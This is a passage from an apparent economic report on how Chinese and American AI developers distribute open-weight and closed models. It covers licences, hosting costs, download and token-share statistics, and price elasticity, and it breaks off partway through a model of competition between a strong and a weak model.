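Banks, hospitals and public authorities usually need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal liability if something goes wrong. Lower token prices don't help them if they can't sign the supplier's contract. They could run a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers to keep the data in-house, but they would then take on the responsibility themselves.

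## Deployment: release records and the spread of open-weight models

A bank can run many Chinese flagship models on its own computers but few American ones, because American developers usually keep the weights of their best models secret. This difference affects how each country's models reach customers and who can compete on price.

### Five routes to the customer

Developers reach users most directly through their own APIs or apps, where they set the price and keep the revenue. A cloud company may also resell the model for a share of the price, as Amazon does with GPT-6 Astra.

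Public weights allow two more routes. Hosts such as Doubleword can run the model and sell access to it, and customers can run it themselves, as Li Jianian does with GLM-5.2 in Los Angeles. The fifth route is through an app people already use. In February 2025, Tencent added DeepSeek's R1 to WeChat's search, despite having its own models.

All ten developers in the table sell through their own API or apps. The last column names a particular release, because terms can change from one model to the next.

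| Developer | Cloud companies | Public weights | Existing apps in the same group | Licence of one open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Run its public weights | Flagships | – | R1: MIT |
| Moonshot AI | Run its public weights | Flagships | – | Kimi K2: MIT, but very large products must display the name |
| Zhipu | Run its public weights | Flagships | – | GLM-4.5: MIT |
| MiniMax | Run its public weights | Many models | – | M1: Apache 2.0 |
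| Alibaba | Its own | Many sizes, but usually not the largest "Max" models | Shopping | Qwen3: Apache 2.0 |
| Tencent | Its own | Some models | WeChat | Hunyuan-A13B: not for use in the EU, Britain or South Korea |
| ByteDance | Its own | A few, but not Doubao | Douyin | Seed-OSS: Apache 2.0 |
| OpenAI | Amazon, Microsoft | gpt-oss only | – | gpt-oss: Apache 2.0 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | None | – | – |
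| Google | Its own | Gemma only | Search, Gmail | Gemma 3: Google's own terms, with banned uses |

ByteDance is the main exception to the Chinese practice of releasing open-weight models, because it keeps the model behind Doubao closed. OpenAI is an exception among American developers, because it released gpt-oss-120b, one of the most popular large open models worldwide.

Some American companies publish much bigger models. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, with 952 billion, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarizes a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. But in five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original open model from the United States had fewer than 130 billion parameters. The largest Chinese one had at least 754 billion in all seven months.

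### What the licences allow

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and sell a model if they keep the licence notice. Over 80% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences like these, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026).

Developers sometimes add conditions to their licences. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Displaying the name costs a host almost nothing, but a licence that required a share of the host's revenue would raise the lowest price at which the host could sell.

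Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with unrestricted licences were losing download share, mainly to models whose licences ban certain uses. Such bans rarely stop an ordinary host from competing on price.

None of these licences makes a model fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases. It found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, although companies that host the models don't need that information to sell tokens.

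### How open weights limit a price

A host covers its computing costs if it charges at least this much:

break-even price per million tokens = hourly rent of the chips / millions of tokens sold per hour

According to DeepSeek's traffic figures for one day in February 2025, it used about 1,814 chips and produced about 7 billion output tokens an hour. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips would cost $3,628 an hour to rent. Even if output tokens had to cover all of that rent, the break-even price was $0.52 per million, while R1's posted price was $2.19. A host as efficient as DeepSeek could therefore have charged a quarter of DeepSeek's price. A host that rented the same chips but sold half as many tokens would have needed to charge $1.04.

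DeepSeek's V4 Flash is an example from a real competitor. The table gives the cost of 1 million new input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens in August 2026. It assumes that DeepSeek charged double for input at peak times, as it did for output.

| Seller of V4 Flash | Input price | Output price | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, to 16 August | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek, from 17 August, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.35 |
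| DeepSeek, from 17 August, peak | $0.44 | $1.32 | $0.70 |
| Doubleword | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.13 |

Doubleword was about a third cheaper than DeepSeek before the increase and about 80% cheaper than DeepSeek's peak price after it. Customers who could wait for batch processing therefore had good reason to leave DeepSeek.

A coding agent might also use 10 million tokens of cached input in the same job. Before the increase, DeepSeek charged about $0.003 per million for these, so the total would have been $0.23. A host with Doubleword's prices and no discount for cached input would have charged $1.03. Copying the weights doesn't give a host DeepSeek's system for storing and reusing text, or enough traffic to keep its chips busy.

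Competition from other companies that host DeepSeek's models pushes the API price towards those hosts' costs. If DeepSeek's own costs are lower, it can keep the difference, which probably explains how it could earn a high gross margin on its API while giving its models away. But hosts need spare chips to serve the models, and they didn't stop DeepSeek or Zhipu from raising prices in 2026.

Developers can delay this competition by releasing a model's weights after its launch. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and, as Willison noted, promised the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). For almost two weeks, no independent host could undercut the launch price.

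The model is also too large for small hosts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places it in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 1.5 terabytes, roughly the combined memory of eight Nvidia B200 chips, before counting the memory needed for customers' text.

Mozilla attributes much of the fall in prices across the market to open models, especially DeepSeek and Meta's Llama 3.1. A model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and now costs $0.40, according to Business Standard's (2026) report on Mozilla's study. However, Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, and better chips and smaller models would have lowered prices anyway. Some closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, are also very cheap.

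Mozilla found that open models account for about a third of use but only 4% of revenue. If both shares describe the same market, open models earn about a twelfth as much per unit of use as closed ones. Part of that gap exists because customers choose closed models for harder and more valuable work.

Open-weight models can be expensive to use even when the weights are free. For many companies, paying OpenAI or DeepSeek per token is cheaper than hiring someone to maintain a server. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as a major challenge and 23% named deployment difficulty. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

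### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

A shortage of computing power is one likely reason Chinese developers release open-weight models. A developer that can't serve all its users can let other companies serve them. Chan, an analyst interviewed in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, expected large American platforms such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3, which would let the model run on chips that Moonshot didn't have to buy. Chan doesn't think that export controls fully explain the strategy.

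The explanation fits DeepSeek and Moonshot, which both ran short of capacity in 2026. But Anthropic also ran short and kept its weights secret. It had much more to lose if other companies could sell Claude.

Jin and colleagues examined whether American policy affected software developers' behaviour. They counted forks (copies of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub) around four announcements, three of them export controls. Around these dates, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

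The study classified developers by the hour when they made the copy, not by where they lived, and counted any hour up to 17 as Chinese. GitHub records universal time, so if the study used those times, the "Chinese" group also includes developers who made copies during the European working day or the New York morning. The study also measures interest in using open models, not companies' decisions to publish them.

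Distrust abroad gives Chinese developers another reason to release open weights, which let them reach foreign companies that won't send data to China. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper 人民日报, describes running models locally as important for customers with strict privacy requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic have less need to offer this in the United States, where customers are more willing to trust an American supplier.

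Cloud sales are the best explanation for Alibaba's open-weight releases. It can give Qwen away and then charge for the computing, fine-tuning and agent platforms that customers need to use it. Nvidia and AMD have a similar motive. In the first seven months of 2026, the two companies each published more than 200 model repositories on Hugging Face, which no other company did, and many of these models were optimised for the publisher's own chips. DeepSeek has no large cloud business, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

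Most of the evidence on whether openness helps recruitment comes from founders' own statements. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that openness makes a company attractive to them. This is plausible for a small laboratory competing with ByteDance for staff, but showing how much it matters would require hiring data.

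The Chinese state also encourages openness. Jin and colleagues trace this through the five-year plan that began in 2021, a 2025 policy that called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem", and a speech by Xi Jinping in 2026. Yet ByteDance keeps Doubao closed under the same policies, so the state evidently doesn't require companies to publish their best models. American policy documents also favoured open-source AI before the chip controls, and the US Department of Energy now has an open-models programme.

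Openness also suits companies that are behind for a simpler reason. A little-known developer that gives its model away gains users and attention and loses few sales. Meta did this with Llama in 2023. If that is the main motive, Chinese developers may publish less as they catch up. But in November, Moonshot still released the weights of a model that it sold at the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol.

### What the download figures count

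Hugging Face counts a download each time a person or a program requests a model's files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on the site. Chinese models passed American ones in downloads in late July 2025 and had a total of 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models.

China's lead in downloads comes almost entirely from Alibaba's Qwen, which accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

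Later figures are larger and harder to compare:

- Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen in 2026 by mid-August, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade-promotion council.
- Alibaba claims over 3 billion for Qwen. CCPIT describes this as the total to date on all platforms, while Fortune (2026) reported it as the total for six months.
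- China's industry ministry puts downloads of all Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, 人民日报 reported in November.

Most of these downloads are of small models that don't compete with Claude or GPT. According to 腾讯科技, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads where the model's size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Small models are downloaded so often partly because automated tests fetch them repeatedly. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 once and uses it to serve a million customers counts as one download.

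The American exceptions do well among large models. By May 2026, developers had downloaded gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million times and R1 24.8 million times. To compare models of similar size at the same age, Lambert and Brand also divide each model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model in its size class. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 20, while DeepSeek-V3.2 never reached 1. Zhipu's GLM-5 reached 20 after 30 days, so Chinese flagships can also spread quickly.

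A month after its release, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the downloads that R1 had at the same point, and under 5% of gpt-oss's, according to NIST.

### Use in scientific papers

Published research is better evidence of use, because authors say which model they worked with. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for model names. Because names such as "Llama" and "Gemini" have other meanings, Dunivin trained one classifier to recognise real references to models and another to separate use from mere mention. A third removed statements in which authors disclose that a chatbot helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

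Dunivin separates papers that use one model family from papers that compare several. A benchmark study may include Qwen only for completeness, but a researcher who uses a single family has chosen it.

Of the 16,125 papers from 2026 that used a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Chinese models made up 60.5% of that open-weight use, or about 27% of all single-family papers. Qwen appeared in 22.0% of these papers, DeepSeek in 3.0% and Kimi in 0.1%. OpenAI's GPT family was still the most common, but its share had fallen from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%.

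Much of the Chinese models' share comes from papers by researchers in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that among papers that used a single model family in 2026, 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Other open models were slightly less common in the Chinese papers, at 15.0% against 18.5%. A general preference for open models would not explain this pattern, because it should also have raised the use of Llama and Gemma.

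Still, 9.2% is a large rise from 0.3% in 2023, though it is uncertain because Dunivin could find the authors' countries for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The study does not show why researchers chose a model. Possible reasons include price, quality, language and the ability to repeat an experiment later on exactly the same model.

Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that Chinese and American researchers engaged with Chinese open models at similar rates. But they counted model names in the titles and abstracts of preprints, and a paper with Qwen in its title is often a study of Qwen itself. Dunivin's method comes closer to measuring which tools scientists choose.

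### Models built on other models

Developers can also train an open model further for a particular language or job. Jin and colleagues compared 1,981 American and Chinese open models on six benchmarks, using results from April 2023 to March 2025. Of these, 189 were official releases and 1,792 were versions that other developers had made from them. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the official models. Their advantage was greatest among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

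So the quality available for free can keep rising after a release, at no cost to the original developer. The study probably overstates the gain, because the best of 1,792 attempts will beat the best of 189 partly by luck, and people who submit models to a public leaderboard often train them for its tests. The descendants' advantage also shrank as models grew, so they helped least where a buyer might otherwise pay for a flagship.

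Qwen has become the most common starting point for derived models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from it in the summer of 2026, about 2.6 times Meta's total, according to Constellation Research. The number had passed 170,000 by Hugging Face's autumn report, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Alibaba's own figure in August was over 300,000.

South Korea provides the clearest evidence from outside China and the United States. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Developers built 49.3% of them on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In 2023 the shares were 1.2% and 79.5%. Of the 2026 models built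 on Chinese ones, almost all (864) used Qwen. The study counts every published model equally, regardless of how much it is used.

Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the basis for Sea-Lion v4, a model for South-East Asian languages, partly because Qwen already covered 119 languages. Claims about poorer countries rest more on argument than on data. Michael Horowitz, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations collection, expects cheap open models to do especially well in the Global South but gives no figures for their use there.

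American companies use Chinese models as well. 腾讯科技 reported that most open models above 100 billion parameters that Americans published in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese ones. Many were only compressed or converted to run on particular chips, which takes far less commitment than building a product on a Chinese model.

Commercial use of Chinese models in the United States is harder to measure. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies write about both. They suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese models for legal and political reasons. Publication delays could also explain some of the difference. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so many of the patents in the data would have been filed before R1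 made DeepSeek famous.

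## What buyers do when a cheaper model is available

In the week of 3 to 9 August 2026, Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies, while American models handled 9.17 trillion. But cheap models were gaining traffic much faster than revenue, and Chinese models led in spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of task.

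### Tokens and money on OpenRouter

The Chinese lead in tokens grew during the autumn. The table's figures for early September come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and those for November come from its *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The figures for the weeks in between come from 陈's *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (2026) and Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026).

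| Week in 2026 | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | American models | Whole platform | Chinese tokens per American token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 August | 34.25 | 9.17 | – | 3.7 |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 | 2.8 |
| 21–27 September | 62.22 | 14.2 | – | 4.4 |
| 5–11 October | 86.74 | 18.97 | 172 | 4.6 |
| 16–22 November | 111.16 | 19.21 | 210 | 5.8 |

The totals for each country seem to cover only the models at the top of the ranking. In November, the Chinese and American totals together account for 62% of the platform's tokens. In the week to 11 October, the Chinese total rose by 29 trillion tokens while the whole platform grew by 6 trillion. Some of that increase probably came from Chinese models that were already popular and had just moved high enough in the ranking to be included.

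Free models inflate the totals too, but not by enough to put American models ahead. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) report in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that free versions supplied 9% of the tokens they could match to a known model between July and mid-October 2026, down from 33% in early 2025. They could not match another 19% of the traffic. Even if all the free and unmatched traffic had belonged to the leading Chinese models, removing the same proportion in November would leave them with 56 trillion tokens, about three times the American figure.

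A single free model can still distort the ranking for a week. In September an anonymous developer put Space Bunny Alpha on OpenRouter, and it reached third place within days, with almost 14 trillion tokens. 陈 reported that some testers suspected it came from MiniMax, but neither company confirmed this. Anonymous test models on OpenRouter are usually free, so this one's popularity is weak evidence of what buyers would pay for.

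The gap between token volume and revenue is mostly due to the difference in price. About 90% of the traffic to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was cached input, according to Yicai Global, much like the traffic from the coding agent in the price comparison. That agent's job costs $0.60 on V4.1 Flash at peak hours and $18 on Claude Fable 5.2. DeepSeek's October update of V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, which were worth about $3.5 million if its prices had not changed. Fable 5.2 would bring in as much from 2.2 trillion tokens.

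Google's models drew more spending on OpenRouter than Anthropic's on 30 November, for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Google's share of the two companies' combined sales had risen by more than ten percentage points in a week, to 51.5%, after it launched Gemini 4 Neon (Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026)). Both companies are American, and neither report gives a share for Chinese developers, so the August count of categories remains the best direct comparison of spending by country.

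### The same gap at Vercel

Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps, runs a similar gateway and publishes shares of both tokens and spending. It groups models by whether they are open-weight or closed, not by whether they are Chinese or American, but DeepSeek accounted for most of the open-weight traffic in June. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* provides the figures for April to July, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) provides those for August.

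| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In August, customers paid on average about eight times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones. In October, heise online (2026) reported that the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70% in Vercel's next index.

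Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average price per token on the gateway fell by 23.2% in August. Most of the fall came from customers switching models, not from price cuts on the models they already used. If open-weight and closed models had both kept their July prices, the shift in traffic towards open-weight models alone would have lowered the average by about 23%.

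DeepSeek's share of the tokens on Vercel's AI gateway rose from under 1% in April to 22.6% in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026). Its rise was especially fast in consumer apps. In July, Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half and DeepSeek's more than tripled, with most of what Google lost going to DeepSeek. Google also sells cheap, fast models, so this looks like ordinary price competition between close substitutes.

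Fewer companies had adopted open-weight models than the token shares suggest, since a few heavy users can account for a large share of tokens. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

### How much does a lower price increase use?

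Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, which is close to no response. The investor Tunguz (2025) interpreted this as a sign that closed-model developers keep their pricing power for critical work, while open models handle the volume from cost-conscious customers.

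The figure comes from comparing different models, and better models cost more. Suppose a weak model costs $1 per million tokens and sells 100 billion tokens, while a strong one costs $10 and sells 90 billion. A tenfold difference in price then goes with 10% less use, an elasticity of about 0.05. But if the weak model's developer raised its price to $10, buyers could get the strong model for the same money, and the weak one would lose nearly all its sales. A developer deciding what to charge needs to know how buyers would respond to a change in its own price, which a comparison between models doesn't measure.

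Zhang and colleagues get closer to it by accounting for ability. They rebuilt weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026, mainly from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's rankings. They then added posted prices and an ability score based on Artificial Analysis' tests, and fitted an equation of this form:

ln(version's share ÷ share of free and unmatched models) = θ × ability − λ × ln(price) + other factors

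The other factors include speed, the developer and the week. The price coefficient, λ, is estimated at 0.69, about ten times the elasticity in the earlier study. For a version with a small market share, λ is roughly the elasticity its developer faces.

Even an elasticity of 0.69 is probably too low. A developer facing an elasticity below one could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and take in more money, so it should already have raised its price. The ability score also misses qualities such as reliability, and if expensive models are better in those respects, buyers will seem less sensitive to price than they are.

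A sudden price change by one company would give a cleaner test, but DeepSeek's cheap models of January 2025 led to few such changes among its rivals. Among 246 paid models on OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues found 17 price cuts in the eight weeks from 20 January, five of them DeepSeek's own. They therefore also estimated the coefficient in other ways. The last two columns of the table show what each estimate implies for a 10% price cut.

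| Basis of the estimate | Price coefficient | Extra use | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison across models, accounting for ability | 0.69 | 7.5% | −3% |
| Developers' changes to their own prices | 0.87 | 10% | −1% |
| Typical margin, one version on its own | 1.39 | 16% | +4% |
| Typical margin, developer's whole range | 1.87 | 22% | +10% |

The range is wide enough that the same price cut could lower or raise revenue. DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% in the spring. With a coefficient of 0.69, use would eventually grow 2.6-fold and revenue would fall by about a third, but with 1.87, use would grow 13-fold and revenue would more than triple.

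The estimates based on margins assume that developers set prices to maximise profit. Such a developer will choose a high margin if its customers are loyal and a low one if they leave easily, so its margin indicates how price-sensitive it thinks they are. The typical margin here, 73%, comes from comparing developers' prices for open-weight models with the cheapest outside host's price for the same model. The gap varied widely between developers. The cheapest host typically undercut Alibaba by 83% and the French company Mistral by 66%, but Moonshot by only 19% and DeepSeek by 10%.

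DeepSeek and Moonshot charged close to what outside hosts charged for the same models, while Alibaba charged far more than its hosts did. The figures don't show DeepSeek's real margin, because the accounts suggest that it serves tokens more cheaply than outside hosts can. But they are consistent with DeepSeek expecting customers to leave over small price differences.

The study has no separate coefficients for Chinese and American models. Leaving out DeepSeek's versions lowers the main estimate from 0.69 to 0.64, a change well within the margin of error, so DeepSeek's customers alone do not account for the result.

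### What a weaker model has to charge

Ability affects a model's share of tokens far more than small differences in price do. On the scale Zhang and colleagues use, one standard deviation of ability multiplies a version's share by about 15, and the frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. To win the same share as a frontier model, a model that far behind would need to cost 63% less if the price coefficient is 1.87, and 93% less if it is 0.69.

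In July, DeepSeek charged 97% less for V4 Pro's output than Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8, which was enough to meet even the harder condition. Few other Chinese flagships were cheap enough to make up for such a lag. This helps explain why traffic to Chinese developers' models has gone mainly to the very cheap Flash models, and why a discount of a third on a weaker flagship may attract hardly any buyers.

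The value of ability also depends on the use. The table shows, for each of five uses, how much one standard deviation more ability multiplies a version's share and how long a leading version takes to lose half its share of tokens.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Effect of ability on share | Time to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | × 21 | 9 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | × 9 | 29 weeks |
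| Translation | 1% | × 6 | No decline found |
| Legal work | 1% | × 5 | 22 weeks |
| Trivia | 0.1% | × 1.7 | 37 weeks |

Programmers switch quickly to whatever works best, because a coding agent that makes a mistake early can waste hours of work. People asking trivia questions have little reason to pay for a better model. A cheap model clearly has a better chance where an ordinary answer is good enough, although the estimates for the smaller uses are imprecise and those for ability come from before June 2025. The developers of an open-source project told Yicai Global that Chinese models could already do most application work, so only the most complex tasks justified paying tens of times as much.

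### Why leading models lose their customers

Even the best models quickly lose their share of buyers' spending. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 versions that ranked in the top tenth for ability when they launched. Starting from its fourth week on sale, the typical version lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within 12 weeks and about 96% within a year. Among versions still on sale after a year, the typical version's revenue in dollars changed little, because the platform's total revenue grew about twelvefold.

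Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks. Vercel and the researchers measure different things on different platforms, so comparing their figures does not show that switching has sped up.

Zhang and colleagues used older versions with unchanged prices as a baseline to find out which models take share from older ones. If those versions all lose share in the same week, the alternatives must have become more attractive. The researchers then attributed the loss to the models that gained share. Among 28 leading versions still on sale after a year, newer models from rivals accounted for 84% of the loss and the same developer's newer models for 14%. Price changes on older models accounted for almost none of it.

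The sample is small, and rivals' share of the loss could plausibly be as low as 63%. If customers tend to stay with one developer, that developer's own new models take about a third of the loss, but rivals still take most of it.

These findings don't mean that buyers ignore price. The study counts a new model with a very low price as a newer rival, and counts only price changes on models already on sale as price competition. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would therefore count entirely as a new rival, even for customers who chose it because it was cheap. Prices for a given level of ability fell by 71% a year over the period, nearly all of it through new models, which is how most price competition in this market happens.

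A competitor's lower price can matter little when a model leads on quality. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1 at a small fraction of OpenAI's price, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 83% of paid revenue on OpenRouter. Anthropic never changed the model's price, but it released a successor in late February, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost three quarters of that share within four weeks. Rivals also launched comparable models in those weeks.

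### Did DeepSeek lose customers when it raised prices?

On 17 August 2026, DeepSeek raised V4 Flash's blended price almost fourfold, by Zhang and colleagues' measure. Their figures imply that V4 Flash still handled about 23% of OpenRouter's tokens in the last full week of August. Vercel's customers did not go back to closed models either. Open-weight models reached a record 62% of tokens on Vercel's gateway on 22 August, Constellation Research reported.

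By the week of 7 to 13 September, V4 Flash had lost ground. Yicai Global lists its two versions fourth and seventh in the ranking, both below a model with 11.9 trillion tokens. Together they had at most 19% of the platform's traffic. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked first, with 18.2 trillion tokens. After OpenAI's summer price cut, Luna's input price was slightly lower than even V4 Flash's off-peak price.

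The timing suggests that some customers left DeepSeek for Luna, but other explanations are possible. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, and it handled about a trillion tokens in its first 24 hours, so part of V4 Flash's traffic moved to its successor. OpenRouter's customers could also avoid the price increase by using V4 Flash through a cheaper host.

Customers also had little time to react. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the response to a price change takes about five and a half weeks, because developers have to test a new model before they rely on it. V4.1 Flash arrived three and a half weeks after the increase. Their estimates imply that an increase of this size would have reduced V4 Flash's share by between a quarter and a half by then. Its share has fallen by at least a sixth since late August, which is consistent with that range, but confirming it would require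 a figure from before the increase.

DeepSeek recovered quickly once it had a cheaper model to sell. V4.1 Flash led the ranking by late September with 19.6 trillion tokens a week and reached 41 trillion in early October, according to Chu. In the week to 22 November, V4.1 Flash and its October update together handled 38% of all the tokens on OpenRouter. The new model was also better than the old one, so its lower price doesn't fully explain the recovery.

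### Companies that switch or mix models

American companies are among the heaviest users of Chinese models on OpenRouter. In July 2026 they sent about 58% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models, three times the share in mid-January, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* (2026). The share was under 10% in early 2025. DeepSeek was their most popular choice.

In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent, which used 13 models in all, and praised Qwen as fast and cheap. Airbnb used OpenAI's newest models much less in live service. Chesky did not say how much Airbnb saved on tokens by using Qwen. The company had earlier reported that the agent reduced the number of customers who needed a human by 15%, a saving that came from automation regardless of the model used.

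The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the same month that his software company had moved a lot of its work to Moonshot's Kimi K2 because it performed better and cost far less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The company ran Kimi on chips from Groq, in which Palihapitiya had invested, so he was not a neutral customer.

Heavy users more often mix models than replace one supplier with another. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume customers on the company's gateway used more than 30 models on average in the spring of 2026, and it found no loyalty to particular open-weight developers. A company that sends routine requests to a cheap Chinese model and difficult ones to an expensive Anthropic model can appear in the data as a large buyer of Chinese tokens even if most of its money still goes to Anthropic.

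Surveys of large businesses suggest less switching. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic and so has an interest in its success, reported in mid-2025 that only 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded models but kept the same supplier. At the end of that year, it estimated that Chinese open-weight models made up about 1% of businesses' API use of models. Those surveys predate DeepSeek V4. But Yicai Global quotes Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, as saying that some of the world's leading technology companies had only begun to consider Chinese open-weight models for their work, and that interest grew faster in May and June 2026.

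### Whom the marketplaces leave out

OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by editing one line of code, and they pay posted prices. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the part of the market most sensitive to both price and model ability. The data exclude sales through developers' own APIs and cloud companies, models that businesses run on their own computers, and consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Doubao.

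Sales outside the study's data are far larger than those it covers. At posted prices, the paid versions in the study earned about $2.9 billion on OpenRouter in more than two and a half years. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's revenue was almost six times that amount.

Large companies with negotiated contracts probably respond more slowly to a cheaper model. They have to repeat security reviews and tests before switching, and a private discount may already have narrowed the price difference. Most consumers use whichever model the app's owner chooses. OpenAI's free users, for example, had no token prices to compare when the company moved them to GPT-5.6 Luna.

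OpenRouter's rankings also leave out most use inside China, because a company in Shanghai can buy directly from DeepSeek or Alibaba and has little need for a foreign marketplace. The rankings therefore mainly reflect use of Chinese models abroad. They are much less useful for judging how Chinese customers respond when ByteDance or Tencent changes a price at home.

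## Economic theory and investors' reactions: can low prices last?

DeepSeek can afford low prices because its models cost little to run, but it could also charge more and keep the difference. Economists have several explanations for why a company would choose the low price, and each implies something different about how long the price will last.

| Explanation | Why the seller charges little | What should happen next |
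|---|---|---|
| Different quality | Its model is weaker, and some buyers don't need the best | The discount shrinks as the models become more alike |
| Penetration pricing | Customers it wins now will pay more later | The price rises after adoption and customers stay |
| Predatory pricing | Rivals will leave the market | Rivals leave, then the price rises and stays high |
| Selling other services | The model attracts buyers for cloud computing or shopping | Companies with the most to sell charge the least |
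| Scarce capacity | Spare chips earn nothing | The price rises when chips run short and falls when supply improves |

### Two models of different quality

Suppose one developer sells a strong model and another sells a weak one. Each model costs $4 to run on a job, and 100 buyers have one job each. The value of the strong model's work varies evenly across the buyers, from $0 to $100, and the weak model's work is worth half as much to each of them. If each developer chooses its most profitable price given what the other charges, the strong model sells for $32 and the weak one for $10.

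A buyer who values the strong model's work at v dollars prefers it when v − 32 is greater than 0.5v − 10, or when v is above 44. Buyers who value that work at between $20 and $44 choose the weak model, and those who value it at less than $20 buy nothing.

The weak model's developer keeps $6 of every $10, without a subsidy or a cost advantage. The strong model's developer could match the $10 price and win 90 of the 100 buyers, but its profit would fall from $1,568 to $540. The last column of the table shows what happens if the weak model improves until its work is worth 80% as much as the strong model's.

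| | Weak model worth 50% as much | Weak model worth 80% as much |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the strong model | $32.00 | $16.25 |
| Price of the weak model | $10.00 | $8.50 |
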